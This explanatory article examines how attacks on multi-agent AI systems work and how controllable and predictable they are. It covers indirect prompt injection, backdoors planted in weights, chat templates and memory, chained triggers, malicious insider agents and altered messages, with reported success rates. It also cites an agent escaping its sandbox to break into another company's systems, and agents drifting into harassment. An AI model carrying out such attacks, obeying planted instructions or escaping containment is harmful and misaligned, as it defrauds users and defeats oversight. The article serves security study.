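# Attacks on multi-agent AI systems through the environment and through agents' messages: how controllable and predictable they are

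## What does it mean to control or predict an attack on a group of AI agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, or some other learned policy, works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, taking it through a tool and receiving the result. ISO/IEC's standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines the term more broadly, as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared state or delegated actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, warns that several agents in one organisation will almost certainly interact, either because someone instructs them to or because their separate tasks put them in the same operating environment.

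A system is multi-agent if its participants interact, regardless of how many models it runs on. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, counts three agents running on one model as a multi-agent system if each acts as a separate participant. It excludes a chain of planning, criticism and checking that happens entirely inside one participant.

Outsiders can make a group of AI agents behave harmfully through what the agents read or what they tell each other. How much an attacker can control the result is a separate question from how well anyone can predict it.

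### A purchasing team and two bad payments

A company might hand its routine buying to three agents. A reader agent browses suppliers' websites. A planner, or orchestrator, takes requests from staff, divides the work among the others and combines their results. An executor makes payments and is the only agent with credentials for the company's bank account. The agents' tools are a browser, a file store and a payment interface. Their memory is what persists between tasks, such as a list of approved suppliers and account numbers. Their messages are the texts they send one another, such as the reader's price reports to the planner and the planner's payment orders to the executor.

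A harness surrounds the models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes it as the software layer that prepares the model's context, manages memory, runs the tools, supplies credentials and applies approval rules. The harness limits the damage any one agent can do. For example, a hostile reader agent cannot make payments, because its harness gives it no payment tool.

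Suppose the executor opens a supplier's invoice to copy out the amount due. Someone has altered the file to include an instruction to send the money to a different account, and the executor complies. This attack uses the environment pathway, in which something an agent observes, other than a message addressed to it by another agent, sets off harmful behaviour. The environment includes web pages, files, tool results, stored memories and the agent's circumstances. The technique in this example is indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads while doing its task. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, defines it more exactly as an attacker inserting an instruction at some step in the sequence of observations while leaving the user's query unchanged.

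In another version, the invoice is genuine, but the attacker already controls the reader. An agent that the attacker controls is called a foothold. The reader tells the planner that the supplier has changed banks, the planner orders a payment to the new account, and the executor pays. This attack uses the message pathway, in which a message from one agent to another sets off harmful behaviour. Each time malicious influence passes from one agent to another counts as a hop, so this attack took two hops, from the reader to the planner and from the planner to the executor.

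*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes poisoned web pages, altered observations and manipulated sensors from message tampering and agent impersonation. It explains that forged messages get through because communication between agents typically lacks cryptographic authentication, so an agent often identifies its correspondent from the conversation and role descriptions, both of which an attacker can fake. *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS* (2025) adds that language models lack scepticism towards the messages they receive and continue from whatever is in their context. It bases that claim on two works from 2023, so how far it applies to current models needs to be measured.

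The environment and agents' messages are not always separate pathways. A note that one agent leaves in shared memory for another to find is both a message and part of the environment. When the reader summarises a poisoned web page for the planner, the attack travels first through the environment and then through a message.

The two payments also differ in whether the attack needs more than one agent. A lone agent with a browser and a bank account could fall for the altered invoice just as the executor did. Yang and colleagues call this an inherited effect, because it stays largely the same when the tester removes the relation between the agents. The false report of a new bank account works only because one agent acts on what another tells it. An attack on a multi-agent system is therefore not by itself evidence that having several agents made matters worse.

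### Where the attacker stands

A threat model states who attacks, what they can see and change, and what the defender must protect. Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions for an attacker.

An external attacker controls content or services outside the system, such as a supplier's website, and can use them to attack through the environment. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025) studies roughly this kind of attacker, who cannot access the agents' parameters, memory or messages and does not initially know how the agents are connected. However, the attacker can submit queries through the system's public interface and see the final output, which overlaps slightly with the next attacker position.

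A user-level attacker works through an authorised user interface, like an employee who asks the planner for a fraudulent purchase. Strictly, such a request belongs to the environment, because it comes from a person rather than another agent. The classification is awkward, since agents should follow users' requests but not instructions they find in an invoice. *TAMAS* includes an attack in which a request is falsely presented as coming from someone in authority. Once the planner turns such a request into orders for the other agents, the attacker's influence spreads through the agents' messages.

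A member attacker controls one or more of the participating agents, so it can attack through messages from the start. If an agent it controls can also write files that other agents open, the attacker can attack through the environment too.

An infrastructure attacker controls a shared component: the coordinator, the router that delivers messages, the store that holds common state, or the defences. The attacker can then use both pathways, since a router can alter messages and a store can alter what agents observe. In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025), an attacking agent intercepts the messages going to a victim and writes instructions that lead the victim to pass on what the attacker wants. The attacker needs control of the channel but does not need to have compromised any member of the group beforehand.

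Two attackers in the same position can have different capabilities. If both control the reader agent, one may only be able to send messages while the other can also change who receives them. An attacker can also hold more than one position. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) assumes an adversary who controls the user's input and has planted a template in one remote agent. Each part looks harmless until the two are combined. Attackers who are already members of the group were one of the most common settings in the 44 evaluation works that Yang and colleagues audited.

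### Trigger, payload and planting

An agent that misbehaves all the time is easy to notice. The harder case is an agent that behaves well until some condition holds. Matsuoka models this as a conditional policy with two cases, which fit into one line:

$$
p_\theta(a \mid c) = T(c)\,p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid c) + \big(1 - T(c)\big)\,p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid c), \qquad c = (x, e, m, h).
$$

The left side is the probability that the system takes action *a*, given the factors that affect its choice. The action may be a piece of text or an external act such as a payment. The subscript θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. The condition *c* has four parts: *x*, the current conversational input; *e*, the state of the environment, including retrieved documents and tool descriptions; *m*, persistent memory or configuration; and *h*, the state and rules of the harness. The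 trigger predicate *T* tests these four parts and returns 1 or 0. When *T* is 1, the second term is zero and the system draws its action from the malicious distribution. When *T* is 0, the first term is zero and the system draws from the benign distribution. The attacker wants the malicious task to succeed whenever *T* is 1, ordinary work to continue undisturbed whenever *T* is 0, and *T* to become 1 by accident as rarely as possible.

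The formula has no separate symbol for a message from a peer. Matsuoka's list of places where dormant behaviour can enter groups peer messages with emails, documents, web pages and tool results, as short-lived input to the current context. The formula therefore covers attacks through both the environment and agents' messages, but distinguishing them requires asking where whatever made *T* equal 1 came from.

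Three parts of an attack are easy to run together. Suppose that in March a poisoned catalogue leads the reader to save a note in the team's memory, to the effect that large invoices from a certain supplier go to a new account. In June a large invoice from that supplier arrives, entirely genuine, and the executor pays the wrong account. The planting was the writing of the note. The payload is its content, which determines what the harmful act will be. The trigger is the arrival of the June invoice. Matsuoka writes the two stages as

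$$
m^{(1)} = \text{Write}(m^{(0)}, r \mid s), \qquad a = \pi\big(x, t, \text{Retrieve}(m^{(1)}, t)\big),
$$

leaving out here the subscripts for individual agents. A carrier *s* (the catalogue) causes the system to write a rule *r* (the note) into memory, which changes from *m*⁽⁰⁾ to *m*⁽¹⁾. Later a second carrier *t* (the invoice) causes the system to retrieve the rule, and the agent's policy π produces the harmful action. Splitting the attack in this way makes each half look less suspicious. It also changes the repair: replacing the model leaves the note where it was, while rebuilding the memory from trustworthy records can remove it. And the trigger is powerless by itself, since a team without the note would have paid the June invoice correctly.

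A hidden conditional behaviour of this sort is a backdoor. The altered invoice in the first example needed no backdoor, because the same text was both trigger and payload. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) models triggers that appear in the outputs of an agent's planning, memory retrieval or tool use. Triggers can also arrive in messages. *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger* (2026) describes a rule planted in a model's weights that activates only when evidence from several distinct peers crosses a threshold, so no single message is enough to activate it.

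*T* depends on *e*, *m* and *h* as well as on *x*, so a model that passes a test on its own in a chat window could still fail inside a purchasing team. Matsuoka draws this conclusion too.

### Five questions about control

Controllability, in the sense that matters for an attack, is how far the attacker can determine five things.

| Question | In the purchasing team |
|---|---|
| What happens? | Does the money go to the attacker's account, or does the executor merely stall? |
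| Who does it? | Does the instruction reach the executor, or end with the reader, which cannot pay? |
| When? | Does the payment leave on a chosen day, or whenever an agent next opens the file? |
| How widely? | Does the attack divert one payment, or those of every team that shares the supplier list? |
| Can it be stopped? | Can the attacker call it off once it is running, and can the company? |

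An attacker may have good control over one of these and almost none over another. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks*, the adversary writes the user's input and the planted template, but a routing function decides which agent handles which piece. The attacker therefore knows *what* but must rely on probability for *who*. A planted rule gives good control over *when*, as long as the trigger stays secret. Matsuoka points out that someone else may later discover or obtain the trigger, and the original attacker then no longer decides the timing alone.

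The last question covers both the attacker's ability to end an attack, which is part of controllability, and the defender's ability to stop it from spreading or acting, which is containment. Stopping an attack doesn't repair the damage it has done. If the company shuts down the captured reader, for example, the false account number stays in the supplier list. Yang and colleagues find that researchers have evaluated recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

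These five questions are a working definition. The standards and papers closest to the subject measure something else. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) uses "controllability" to mean the property that lets an authorised controller intervene in a system. The system must be able to represent its state to the controller, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. This is the company's control rather than the attacker's, and more control for the attacker does not always mean less for the company. An attacker might steer the executor exactly while the company can still halt it at any moment.

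Control theory comes closer. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defines the reachable set of a language model as all the outputs that some prompt can produce from a given starting state, and calls the model output controllable if every output is reachable from every start. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, extend the idea to dialogues and to chosen features of the output, such as its length or formality. With *N* possible outcomes, they prove that a tester who draws

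$$
m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)
$$

independent samples will, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, have seen every outcome whose probability is *p* or more. For a yes-or-no outcome, with *p* and δ both at 5%, that comes to 72 runs. In their experiments controllability was fragile and depended heavily on the setting.

This framework is rigorous, but it suits an attack on a team of agents poorly. It covers one model that a user addresses turn by turn, whereas an attacker's text may pass through a planner that rewrites it. The guarantee also holds for inputs drawn from a fixed distribution and ignores outcomes rarer than *p*, but an attacker searches for inputs that make a rare outcome likely.

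The most common security metric in the works that Yang and colleagues surveyed is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's stated goal comes about. But only 13 of the 44 evaluations they audited compute one, and those 13 count different events over different units, so a 60% rate in one benchmark may not mean the same as 60% in another. A single rate also gives little information about an attack's timing or reach. The security organisation OWASP has a draft scoring system for agentic AI, but it scores risk rather than an attacker's control.

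### Whose forecast?

Predictability is how well a particular party can forecast the same five things. The party matters because the attacker and defender know different things. The attacker knows the payload and the planted rule, if there is one, but may know nothing about how the agents pass work to each other. The defending company knows its agents' roles and permissions and can read their logs, but it doesn't know the trigger. In the poisoned catalogue example, the attacker could have forecast in March what a large invoice would set off, while the executor looked normal to the company until June.

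No standard measure exists for this either. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, do measure predictability, but they mean by it whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success, and they leave adversarial attacks out of their scope. Their tools could be adapted. Calibration asks whether events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Discrimination asks whether the forecasts separate the cases that succeed from those that fail. The Brier score combines the two, and in the version Rabanser and colleagues use it is

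$$
1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i - y_i)^2,
$$

where *T* is now the number of tasks and not a trigger, *c* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Put the attacker's forecasts, or the company's, in place of the agent's confidence, and let *y* record whether the bad payment went out. Someone who gives every attempt a 60% chance, when 60% of attempts do succeed, scores 0.76 and has perfect calibration, yet cannot say which payment will go astray. That may satisfy a thief who tries a thousand companies. It is of much less use to the company that has to decide which invoice to hold back.

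Forecasting the number of failures also doesn't predict how severe they will be. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that severity in agentic systems is commonly heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures do little harm and a few are catastrophic. For example, a company might forecast quite well how many payments will be misdirected in a year and still be ruined by one of them.

An attacker can control an attack without predicting its effects accurately, as long as they can observe those effects and adjust. The interceptor in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, for example, reviews how far its previous instructions advanced the goal and then writes new ones. An attacker who plants a web page and leaves can't make such corrections, so they have to predict its effects correctly in advance.

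### Harm without an attacker

So far, a person has always been behind the bad payment. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a threat model should also state the source of intent. The source is external when a human operator sets the harmful objective, and internal when the behaviour arises from what the agent learned or from a badly chosen reward. It is hybrid when a person sets a broad goal and the agents decide how to carry it out.

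The purchasing team could suffer the same loss in any of three ways. A fraudster could alter an invoice. An executor whose training rewarded quick settlement could receive a duplicate invoice, sent without ill intent, and pay it to clear the queue. A criminal could tell an agent to extract money from purchasing teams and let it choose the method. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues stress that the damage may look identical but the remedies differ: access controls on users in the first case, a redesigned reward or closer monitoring of learned behaviour in the second, and limits on delegation in the third.

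The distinction also determines which of the earlier questions apply. When the harm arises within the agent, there is no attacker whose control could be measured, so the remaining question is whether the company can foresee and contain the behaviour. In the hybrid case, the person still chooses the aim but gives up some control over who acts, when and how. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues expect the amount of autonomy delegated to affect how unpredictable an attack is and how far it reaches.

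## How does something in the environment set off harmful behaviour?

An agent's environment can set off harmful behaviour in three ways. Something the agent reads may contain a harmful instruction. Something it observes may match a condition that an attacker planted earlier in the model or the software around it. Or the agent may respond harmfully to an ordinary situation, with no attacker involved.

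### Instructions in what the agent reads

Indirect prompt injection needs a place that the attacker can write to and the agent will read. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a procedure for finding such places. They look for fields that can hold free text, such as the body of an email, because a field like a timestamp can't carry an instruction. For each field, they check that one tool can write to it and another can read it. Then they record the agent doing its normal work and keep only the fields it reads. In the purchasing team, the notes line of an invoice would probably qualify.

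The agent calls the reading tool because its task requires it. The harness puts the result into the model's context, next to the user's request, and the model has no reliable way to determine which of the two to follow. If it follows the planted text, the agent calls another tool, and that call causes the harm.

Mou and colleagues tested seven models on 87 tasks in 28 simulated environments, with almost 16 steps in the average task. They wrapped the harmful task in six styles of text, then ran programmed checks on the final state of the environment to see whether the agent had carried it out. These are the success rates for three of the styles, under the names the researchers gave them:

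| Model | Basic combined | Tool selection | Reasoning criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.2% | 75.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 59.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.7% | 65.9% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 32.6% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 73.3% | 40.0% |

The basic style, which older benchmarks used, has almost stopped working on these models. The newer styles often succeed, but the best one for GPT-5 is not the best one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an attacker who doesn't know which model runs the agent can't be sure which style to plant. Newer models are not always harder to attack. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most styles better than their predecessors did, but both did worse against "reasoning criteria".

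Position also matters. Mou and colleagues held the style of text fixed and found that attacks worked better when the agent met them early in its task and when they were in the last field of a tool's output. Attacks also worked better in free-form text than in structured formats such as JSON. An outsider who fills in one field of a supplier form usually controls none of this, because the harness sets the format and the order of the fields.

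### Observations that activate a backdoor

The observation that activates a backdoor can be harmless in itself, like the genuine June invoice. In an early paper, *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) distinguished active from passive attacks. An active attacker puts the trigger directly into the agent's input, while a passive attacker has no such access and leaves the trigger in the environment for the agent to find.

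Three small open models were fine-tuned on agent tasks with half the training data poisoned. In the active attack, an operating-system agent learned to download and run a malicious file when a certain phrase appeared in a user's command. In the passive attacks, the trigger was in the environment. A shopping agent learned to buy a particular product whenever it came across it, and a web-browsing agent learned to click a hidden button. The active attack succeeded in 85% to 100% of triggered tests and the passive ones in 91% to 100%, so placing the trigger in the environment made the attack no less reliable, provided the agent came across it. Without the trigger, no test produced the harmful action, but the test sets were small and could have missed an accidental activation rate of a percent or so.

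Those figures come from models that the attacker had trained. *BackdoorAgent* re-created the attack on five much larger open models by altering the running agent's planning component, and the attack succeeded in only 7% to 27% of triggered runs. The tasks also differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that a success rate for one way of planting a backdoor applies to another.

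Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, made activation depend on several observations in a fixed order. Their attacker supplies the victim with a ready-trained shopping agent whose hidden goal is to buy the most expensive item. A rare string in the user's request starts the chain. It makes the agent take a wrong step, which leads to a page containing the next trigger, and acting on that trigger leads to the page with the one after it. The attacker finds the later triggers by exploring the shop beforehand and picking out words that are unique to the pages along the route. Stage *k* of the attack runs at step *t* only if

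$$
tr_k \in o_t \quad \text{and} \quad S_t = \{tr_1, \dots, tr_{k-1}\},
$$

where *o* is what the agent currently observes and *S* is the set of triggers it has already met and acted on. If a link is missing, the agent goes back a step and behaves normally.

In four text-based models, each of the three stages succeeded in 95% to 100% of test runs that contained the full chain. Incomplete chains set off the harmful action in at most 4% of runs, and usually in none. The poisoned training also made one model, AgentLM-7B, better at ordinary shopping tasks. It completed 38% of them before the poisoning and 68% afterwards, while a copy trained only on clean examples completed 56%. A company that chose its shopping agent by performance could therefore have picked the backdoored one. The two general-purpose models did better with clean training.

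An attacker can plant a backdoor without training the model. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) hid one in the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. Many open models come with this program in the same file. The attacker adds a few lines that check the latest message for a trigger. If the trigger is there, the template places a hidden instruction before the operator's instructions. Otherwise, it produces the same text as the original template. The attacker then republishes the file and waits for people to download it.

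Fogel and colleagues chose triggers that victims would produce on their own. In one demonstration, a browsing agent shopped at a mock store, and the trigger was a pair of labels that appear on any card-payment form. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three runs that never reached a checkout. In another demonstration, a developer made an everyday request, asking a coding agent to make an application ready for production. The agent added a script from the attacker's server to the web page it had built.

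Fogel and colleagues ran 2,268 episodes of AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents doing office, banking and travel tasks, to measure how often such an attack works, since a handful of runs can only show that it is possible. With the trigger in the user's request, the attacker's goal was achieved in 69% of episodes for GPT-OSS-20B, 61% for Mistral-8B and 19% for Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen3-8B's rate was low because its long reasoning often reached its length limit or stayed on the user's task, which Fogel and colleagues do not count as a safety property.

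### Rare triggers and common ones

An attacker needs a trigger that avoids accidental activations and that the intended victims will encounter. Fogel and colleagues call these properties specificity and prevalence. Increasing one often reduces the other.

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the ordinary things an agent observes happen to match the trigger. If the observations are independent, the chance of at least one activation over *n* of them, with the attacker doing nothing, is

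$$
1 - (1 - f)^n.
$$

In the purchasing team, the trigger might be a made-up reference code that no genuine invoice contains. Then *f* is practically zero, and nothing happens until the attacker gets an invoice with the code to the team. The attacker can choose the day and the amount. Alternatively, the trigger might be the words "final reminder", which appear on one invoice in fifty. The backdoor has an 87% chance of firing within a hundred invoices, with no further effort. Across a thousand companies that each process a hundred invoices, it would fire about 2,000 times. But the attacker no longer chooses the day, the company or the amount, and each firing gives somebody another chance to notice.

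Even a very low rate of accidental activation matters when an agent makes many decisions. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in simulated robots that use a world model, a learned simulator for predicting the results of actions before taking them. The trigger was a coloured ball in the camera's view. On one task, no more than 0.05% of the decisions made without the ball fell close to the attacker's chosen action. At a rate of 0.05%, and again assuming independence, an agent that makes 1,000 decisions without the trigger has a 39% chance of coming close to that action at least once. This hardly matters if the result is a small movement of a robot arm, but an accidental bank transfer could reveal the attack months early.

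The near-zero rates for chat templates need careful reading for a different reason. A template that checks for an exact phrase does nothing when the phrase is absent, so a test without the phrase was bound to find almost no activations. The benchmark runs do not measure how often real users type the phrase at a moment that doesn't suit the attacker.

An attacker can use common words as triggers and still set off few accidents by requiring several triggers. If three independent conditions each hold once in a hundred observations, all three hold together once in a million. However, all three must also hold when the attacker wants them to. Qiu and colleagues make this more likely by having each harmful step lead to the next trigger, though this works only while the shop stays as it was when the attacker explored it.

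### When the trigger is how someone behaves

A trigger can be another agent's pattern of movement, as well as text or an object, because agents in a shared world can see what others do. The evidence for movement triggers comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward, and mostly from games.

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) used two-player contests between simulated bodies, such as races and sumo wrestling. The trigger was the opponent standing still for a while. To plant the backdoor, the researchers trained one policy to win and another to lose as quickly as possible. They recorded games in which the victim switched from the winning policy to the losing one once the opponent froze, then trained a single network to imitate those recordings. The network needed a memory so that the victim would keep losing after the opponent started moving again.

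The trigger reduced the victim's share of wins in all four games: from 50% to 24% in a race between four-legged bodies, from 47% to 10% in a race between humanoids, from 50% to 17% in a blocking game and from 28% to 11% in sumo. The attacker could prevent the victim from winning much more reliably than it could win itself. In the humanoid race, most of the triggered games ended in a draw, so the victim also lost less often with the trigger (21%) than without it (52%).

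Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) extended the idea to a team in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Eight soldiers fought a computer-controlled enemy in the video game StarCraft, and only one of them had a backdoor. The trigger was an enemy unit that moved back and forth at set distances from that soldier over five time steps. Each position would look normal on its own, so a filter that examines one moment at a time is unlikely to detect the trigger.

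Once the pattern was complete, the backdoored soldier walked away from the fight but stayed where its teammates could see it. Some of them moved to worse positions or stopped firing, and the enemy killed the rest. The team won more than 90% of games without the trigger and fewer than 10% with it. The attack required no messages because the teammates were responding to what they saw. It reduced the team's win rate by about 13% when Yu and colleagues rewarded the soldier in training only for changing its teammates' next actions, and by about 92% when they gave equal weight to making the team do badly.

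These agents are small networks trained for a single game, so the figures don't apply to language models, but the mechanism might. For example, a purchasing agent could in principle learn to treat three revisions of a supplier's quote within an hour as a trigger, and none of the messages would look like an instruction.

### Harm that nobody planned

An ordinary feature of the environment, such as a customer who is about to leave, can also set off harmful behaviour, even when no one has planted anything. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives some hypothetical cases. In one, a company tells an agent to stop customers from cancelling. The agent discovers that guilt-inducing messages reduce cancellations, and it escalates to harassment. In another, a badly configured price-monitoring agent sends so many requests that it overwhelms another company's service.

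Chocron and colleagues also cite a real incident from 2026, in which an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its evaluation. No one connected the two until the investigations came together. Chocron and colleagues treat this as an example of an agent whose effective goals diverged from its assignment.

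Incidents alone can't be used to measure how often an ordinary situation has such an effect. That takes an experiment comparing agents with and without a planted instruction. Fogel and colleagues made this comparison in their tests on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. They gave agents in ten professional roles a set of legitimate tools plus one harmful tool with a plausible description, and ran 1,600 episodes across three models and four conditions. In the control condition, the chat template was clean and the trigger phrase was absent, so nothing told the agent to prefer the harmful tool. GPT-OSS-20B still chose it in 17% of episodes, and the active backdoor doubled this to about 34%. The control setting was not entirely innocent, though, because a tester had supplied the harmful tool.

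Qiu and colleagues tested a more everyday disturbance on unpoisoned shopping agents. They replaced the shop's first reply with an empty one, as a faulty connection might. AgentEvol-7B, which completed 80% of its tasks in normal conditions, completed none. When they instead gave each reply a 30% chance of being replaced with an irrelevant one, it completed 58%. The experiment measured failure, not harm. But failure can easily lead to harm when an executor has a bank account, because an agent that gets no confirmation of a payment might pay again.

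### Forecasting the agent's path

A trigger or an instruction has no effect if the agent never comes across it, so an attacker has to get it in front of the agent. An authority has to do the same in Chocron and colleagues' scheme for tracing a harmful agent to its owner. The authority plants recognisable markers in content that the agent reads, then asks the model's vendor to search its logs for them.

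If the agent accepts contact, for example through a support chat or a telephone line, the authority can place the content in the conversation on demand and knows exactly when the agent received it. If the agent only starts its own interactions, the authority must place the content beforehand and estimate where the agent will go. Chocron and colleagues call this indirect injection, a broader term than indirect prompt injection because the content need not be an instruction.

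How hard it is to estimate an agent's path depends on the agent's habits. A purchasing agent that checks the same price page every morning has a fixed path. One that works through a catalogue in order has a predictable path, and will probably meet content placed a few pages ahead. One that searches the web for any cheap supplier of printer ink has only a pattern, so the attacker can at best prepare the sort of page that such an agent tends to visit. Content placed off the path does not affect its intended target, but in a public place it may still affect an agent that the attacker never had in mind.

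A wrong forecast is a common way to fail. Mou and colleagues began with 191 working environments, and in only 88 of them did they find a valid injection point that the agent would reach during its task. They dropped the others, so their success rates apply to text that lies on the agent's path. An attacker in the field faces a product of several chances:

$$
P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{intact} \mid \text{read}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{intact}).
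$$

If the agent has a one-in-five chance of opening the page, the 59% rate for GPT-5 falls to about 12%, assuming the text arrives whole. But Chocron and colleagues point out that browsing agents strip text out of web pages or summarise them, and that agents shorten their own history when it grows too long. Any of these steps can remove an exact code word, while a trigger based on the page's meaning is more likely to survive.

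Attackers have some ways around the forecasting problem. Chain-of-Trigger steers the agent along a route that the attacker has already explored. The checkout trigger uses a place that every successful shopping trip passes through. An attacker who runs the web server can also see when the agent visits instead of predicting it, although only once the agent has arrived. Chocron and colleagues' authority similarly uses files that send an alert when someone opens them.

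### How much the attacker controls

The attacker writes the payload and can sometimes control the agent's action precisely, but this does not guarantee control over the outcome. In *TrojanWorld*, one type of robot agent came close to the attacker's chosen movement on simulated desk tasks while a ball was in view, but its success rate fell by only 6% because it could recover once the ball was gone.

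An attack's side effects are also hard to control. One of Mou and colleagues' injection styles reduced GPT-4.1's completion of its proper tasks from 79% to 41%, a drop that an attentive user would notice. The same style left Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate unchanged at 83%.

Attackers have some influence over whether an attack succeeds through their choice of entry point. *BackdoorAgent* compared seven attacks that entered through an agent's planning, memory or tools. Against the GPT models, attacks through memory had an average success rate of 78% across attacks and tasks, compared with 60% through tools and 44% through planning. The paper's abstract describes these figures as the persistence of triggers, but they are average success rates. Each entry point was also tested with a different set of attacks, so part of the gap may come from the attacks themselves. Individual results varied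 widely around these averages. On a web-shopping task, one planning attack succeeded in 97% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in none with GPT-4o mini, so an attacker who tested it on only one of these models would have made a very poor forecast for the other.

An attacker's control over timing depends on how the victim agent remembers. Huang and colleagues showed the ball for 16% of an episode, at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. An agent with a lasting internal memory failed its task completely when the ball appeared early or midway, and its success rate fell by 75% when the ball appeared late. An agent that planned afresh from recent observations lost only 15% to 18% of its performance regardless of when the ball appeared, but almost all of it when the ball stayed in view throughout. Moving the ball by two centimetres also weakened the attack in three of the four directions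 tested. Huang and colleagues ran these tests in simulation, with ten episodes per condition. Real lighting and moving cameras would probably make the attacker's job harder.

The memory that lets a brief trigger work also makes the attack hard for the attacker to stop. In the agents with lasting memory, the harmful behaviour often continued after the ball had gone. Yu and colleagues set the length of their StarCraft attack at 20 time steps during training, so the attacker cannot change it during the game. Someone who plants text on a web page can delete it from the page, but not from the context of an agent that has already read it.

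Attackers have the least control over whom the attack affects. Fogel and colleagues' poisoned model file affects anyone who downloads it, and one file can hold several triggers, perhaps one for shoppers and another for programmers. The attacker can therefore choose the kind of victim but not the individuals. Within a team, a trigger directly affects only the agents that observe it, unless one of them passes it on.

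## How does a message from another agent set off harmful behaviour?

A message from another agent enters a model's context much as an invoice does, but the executor expects information from an invoice and orders from the planner. A harmful order from the planner can therefore look like any other. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that traditional distributed software rarely treats text from a peer as new policy. Agents routinely do, and according to *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS*, most frameworks let them act on messages without any verification.

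An attacker still needs a way to send such a message or to change one.

| Threat model | Foothold | What the attacker sees | What the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious member | One agent in the group | That agent's context, including messages and decisions from the agents connected to it | What the agent says and decides in each round |
| Altered message | Some of the links between agents | The messages on those links | Which messages to change, how, and when to leave them alone |
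| Outside agent | A connection between the victim's agent and the attacker's | The delegated task and the victim's replies | What to say, and how many turns to add before finishing the task |

None of these positions lets the attacker directly edit the recipient's instructions or memory.

### A member that works against the group

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, tested a malicious insider in a simple game. Three honest agents and the insider, all running on GPT-4o, start at random positions on a line numbered from 0 to 20. In each round, every agent broadcasts a short message and chooses a new position. The honest agents succeed if all three reach the same position within ten rounds, and the insider tries to prevent this while appearing cooperative. The researchers prompted each honest agent to be stubborn, suggestible or neutral,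 and played 50 games with each of the ten possible combinations.

The researchers compared two kinds of insider. The first had a hidden instruction to prevent agreement. For the second, they recorded 1,000 games and trained a small network to predict how each type of agent would move in response to the insider. They then used reinforcement learning to train an attack policy against that network. The second insider chose only a position, which a fixed template turned into a message.

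The honest agents agreed in 95% of games when a neutral agent took the insider's place, in 86% with the prompted insider, and in 83% with the trained one. Each figure comes from 500 games, so an insider clearly reduces agreement, but the difference between the two insiders could be due to chance.

The averages don't show how much the effect varied between groups. The trained insider cut agreement from 96% to 70% in groups of two stubborn agents and a suggestible one, but agreement rose from 82% to 96% in groups of two stubborn agents and a neutral one. With fifty games per mix of agents, chance could explain some of the difference, but an attacker could not count on the same result in every group.

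An insider that relied on a classifier to identify its victims' personalities did almost as well as one that was given them from the start. The classifier identified every agent's personality correctly from one game. Identifying personalities was probably easier than it would be in practice, because each agent followed one of three scripts.

This insider was trained to block agreement, which is easier than steering a group to a chosen result. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), which also varied the share of malicious members, found that most failures occurred because groups never agreed, rather than because they agreed on a corrupted value. In the purchasing team, such an attacker could delay a payment more easily than redirect it.

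### A message altered on the way

An attacker who controls a link between agents can turn an honest agent's message into a harmful one, and the recipient still sees the honest agent's name on it. Encryption does not always prevent this. *MIRROR* (2026) describes agents that communicate through third-party gateways or brokers, which legitimately decrypt the traffic and can therefore read and change it.

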